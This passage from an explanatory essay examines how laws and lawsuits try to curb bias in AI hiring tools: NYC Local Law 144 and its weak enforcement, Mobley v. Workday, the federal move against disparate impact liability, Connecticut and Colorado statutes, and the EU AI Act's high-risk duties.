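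The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.43 has complied and can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. Publishing the figures therefore reduces bias only if applicants, customers or lawyers respond to them, and the possibility of a response gives an employer with bad figures a reason not to publish. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability.

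Employers can fairly easily claim that their tools fall outside the city's law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can say, perhaps sincerely, that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. But in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who made the final choice themselves still reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly. So a tool's output can apparently determine who gets through even when the tool doesn't meet the city's definition.

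The early results were poor. *Null Compliance* examined 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to a problem with interpreting these numbers. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law, doesn't use a hiring tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of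 the bias auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

These were what the Comptroller called potential problems with the audits and their publication, not findings that 17 tools were biased. But all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review left out every employer that had published nothing. One would expect most of the violations to be among those employers.

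The department mostly waited for complaints, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that it received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's auditors made twelve test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

At this level of enforcement, the fines give employers little incentive to audit. Suppose an employer skips its audit for a year and would owe the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500, if caught. If the city catches one such employer in a hundred, the expected fine is $5,475, far less than the $30,000 cost of the test in the earlier example.

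The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. Because the department doesn't look for violations, the small number it has found is weak evidence that they are rare.

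The department may enforce the law more strictly under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advises companies in the city to reassess their compliance. Stricter enforcement would produce more published ratios, but whether it would make the tools fairer still depends on what people do with the ratios.

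### The case against Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no law requires it to publish. The most important American test case for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race.

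Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law applies to a vendor. The federal statutes cover employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it only supplies software. Before a hearing in May 2024, Judge Rita Lin asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* interprets her questions as concern about leaving vendors outside the law. The employers in her example might not know what the service did, and the vendor would not be the applicants' employer.

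In July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to it functions they traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. On this reasoning, a vendor would not be an agent if its software merely applied an employer's own rule, for example by removing applicants without a required licence. Mobley alleged that Workday's software went further, recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

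The theory that vendors can be liable matters for incentives because the vendor has the model. If only employers can be liable, each one has to find the bias in its own small share of the records and then persuade the vendor to fix it. A vendor that is liable for the results at hundreds of employers has much more to lose from a biased model than any one of them does, and it can fix the model for all of them.

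In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in May 2025 that people over 40 could join an age discrimination claim as a group, called a collective. The court explained that the members shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. At this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, and the only direct consequence was that other applicants would receive a notice inviting them to join. The court also noted that Workday could ask it to break up the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

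Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 added a second way Workday could be held liable, under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that this law did not cover applicants who lived and sought work in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she let these applicants' claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under the California law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers were liable for theirs.

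In the same ruling, the judge allowed a claim that the tools use signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability to proceed. She decided only that the new allegations fell within the changes she had already allowed the plaintiffs to make, though some coverage made this sound like an endorsement of the theory. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

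In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes of applicants for claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of these people. It says that two companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.

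Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. A long run of rejections therefore doesn't prove that a tool is biased. But the comparison doesn't show that the features are fair either, because people who join such a case have mostly been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not analysed age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

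Missing data can hamper even a lawsuit with access to internal records, just as it hampers ordinary audits. Courts have sometimes found substitutes. In an age discrimination case against Google, a court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates to identify older applicants.

Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on both of Workday's filings for 9 March 2027. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools look only at job qualifications. The judge rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate. Almost four years into the case, the rulings have resolved a good deal about who can be sued, but no court has yet decided whether any of Workday's tools has a disparate impact.

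### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact liability, the doctrine on which the case depends. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give such cases low priority.

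On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in the opinion mentioned earlier that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever its likely intent.

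This argument is strongest where an employer treats the numbers as a target. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.72 may fear a lawsuit that it could win only after years of proving that its test predicts good work. It can avoid that risk by moving a few invitations from one racial group to another until the ratio reaches 0.80, but it has then rejected some people because of their race, which the same Act forbids. The Office of Legal Counsel would instead let claimants use a disparity only as evidence to "smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

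Defenders of the doctrine can reply that a disparity alone does not make an employer liable, because the employer can still justify the practice at the second step. Many remedies also do not involve selecting anyone by race or sex. If a job requires lifting 30 pounds, replacing a 100-pound test with a 30-pound one helps every applicant who can lift 30 pounds but not 100, including many men.

Software strengthens their case, because it can exclude a group without anyone intending or noticing it. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, the makers of a screener like Ted's would face little legal risk, as would an employer that never checked its results by race. The danger of quotas is a good reason to be careful about treating 0.8 as a goal, but a weaker reason to excuse a disparity that serves no purpose and that the employer could remove with a better test for everyone.

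The opinion has not changed the law. It binds only the EEOC (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*), and private plaintiffs can still sue (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). But an applicant who can't afford a lawyer has lost a public agency that might have brought her case. Crowell & Moring expects future challenges to the doctrine to use the department's arguments (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). If one reached the Supreme Court and succeeded, private disparate impact claims under the Civil Rights Act could disappear too. The age claims against Workday rest on a different statute, which the opinion does not directly address.

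Employers already faced pressure from politicians and applicants' lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion can make it harder for them to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

### What the states have done

States can keep or extend their own discrimination laws regardless of what federal agencies do, as the California claims against Workday show. Two states that passed new AI laws in May 2026 took different approaches.

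Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from defending themselves against discrimination complaints by saying that an automated tool made the decision (lawsnap, *Connecticut Just Barred the “Algorithm Did It” Defense*). The law, which builds on the state's existing ban on employment discrimination, also covers the use of a tool that has a discriminatory effect. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions*, whoever hears the complaint must consider any evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it. This includes the quality of the tests, how recent they were, the results and what the employer did in response.

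Connecticut's rule comes closer than Local Law 144 to correcting the incentive in the cost example, where not knowing about a tool's bias protected the employer. Under this rule, failing to test can count against an employer, and a good repair can count in its favour. But the rule applies only once somebody complains, and it would have to make leaving a tool untested much riskier before testing and repairing became the cheapest choice.

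The law does not require employers to assess their tools for risk. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) describe its other employment provisions as transparency and disclosure rules, which will apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027. Telling applicants about a tool should at least make complaints more likely.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out yearly impact assessments. Its replacement, SB 26-189, drops both the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

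The duties left in Colorado's replacement for its AI Act are to disclose the use of automated tools in important decisions, keep records and respect certain consumer rights. Only the attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A developer in Colorado will then have to document its system, but the new law gives it no general duty to check the system for bias.

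### What the European Union will require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to do most of the work before a system reaches the market. It classes tools for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk. The developer of such a tool must manage its risks throughout its life, examine the training and test data for possible bias, and take measures to prevent and reduce that bias. It must also write technical documentation, test the tool's accuracy, and design the tool to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the tool, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets these requirements.

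The employer must also follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep the logs it controls, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the tool. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The official reason for the delay, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that the technical standards companies need to apply the rules were not ready. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally exempt tools already on the market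 unless their design changes significantly, so a biased screener sold in 2026 could stay in use for years without meeting these requirements.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company has to agree that a tool is fair before an employer uses it. Authorities can ask for the documents later and punish a developer whose assessment was poor. The Act sets no maximum disparity, so developers still have to choose a standard of fairness. European equality law already forbids unjustified indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, and rejected applicants can sue under it now. The AI Act should eventually make it more likely that the records they need exist.

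### Comparing audits, liability and prior approval

No American or European law yet requires a regulator to approve a private employer's hiring tool for fairness. The last row of the table therefore describes what such an approval requirement could do. The EU's self-assessment is a weaker version of it.

| Form of pressure | What it can detect | Who must act | Evidence that it has reduced bias |
|---|---|---|---|
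| Published audits | Gaps between groups for which the auditor has data | The employer, then someone who reads the results | Research audits have led to repairs, but nobody has shown this for Local Law 144 |
| Liability | Harm to real applicants, including harm from how recruiters used the scores | A rejected applicant, with a lawyer and access to records | Indirect: it has influenced what some vendors aim for |
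| Prior approval | Bad data, missing tests and gaps in trial results, before the tool rejects anyone | The developer and a regulator | None yet for hiring tools |

The best evidence for audits comes from ones that no law required, such as Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health algorithm. The researchers had a hospital's full records, knew which question to ask and took the results to a company that was willing to respond. Hiring an auditor to calculate a set of ratios once a year does not guarantee any of these conditions. Finding out whether Local Law 144 has helped would require comparing disparities at the same employers before and after July 2023, preferably alongside similar employers in cities without such a law.

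Liability has probably influenced model design. Pymetrics trained its models to avoid adverse impact, a concept from the federal guidelines on employee selection, and it likely chose that standard because its customers worried about lawsuits. Its models still failed the standard for some positions. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, vendors will lose this shared standard.

Lawsuits are also slow. Vendors may replace their models several times before a court rules on one, and applicants receive any damages long after they needed the jobs. Prior approval could prevent some of that harm, but the regulator would need enough staff to examine thousands of tools. New York's department struggled to review 32 published audits.

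Approval would be most useful for faults that are visible in advance, such as a poor prediction target or too few women in the training data. A regulator could not see how recruiters would later use the scores or how the pool of applicants would change. It would also have to ask for results by position, because it would have approved pymetrics if it had judged the tool by the vendor's published figures.
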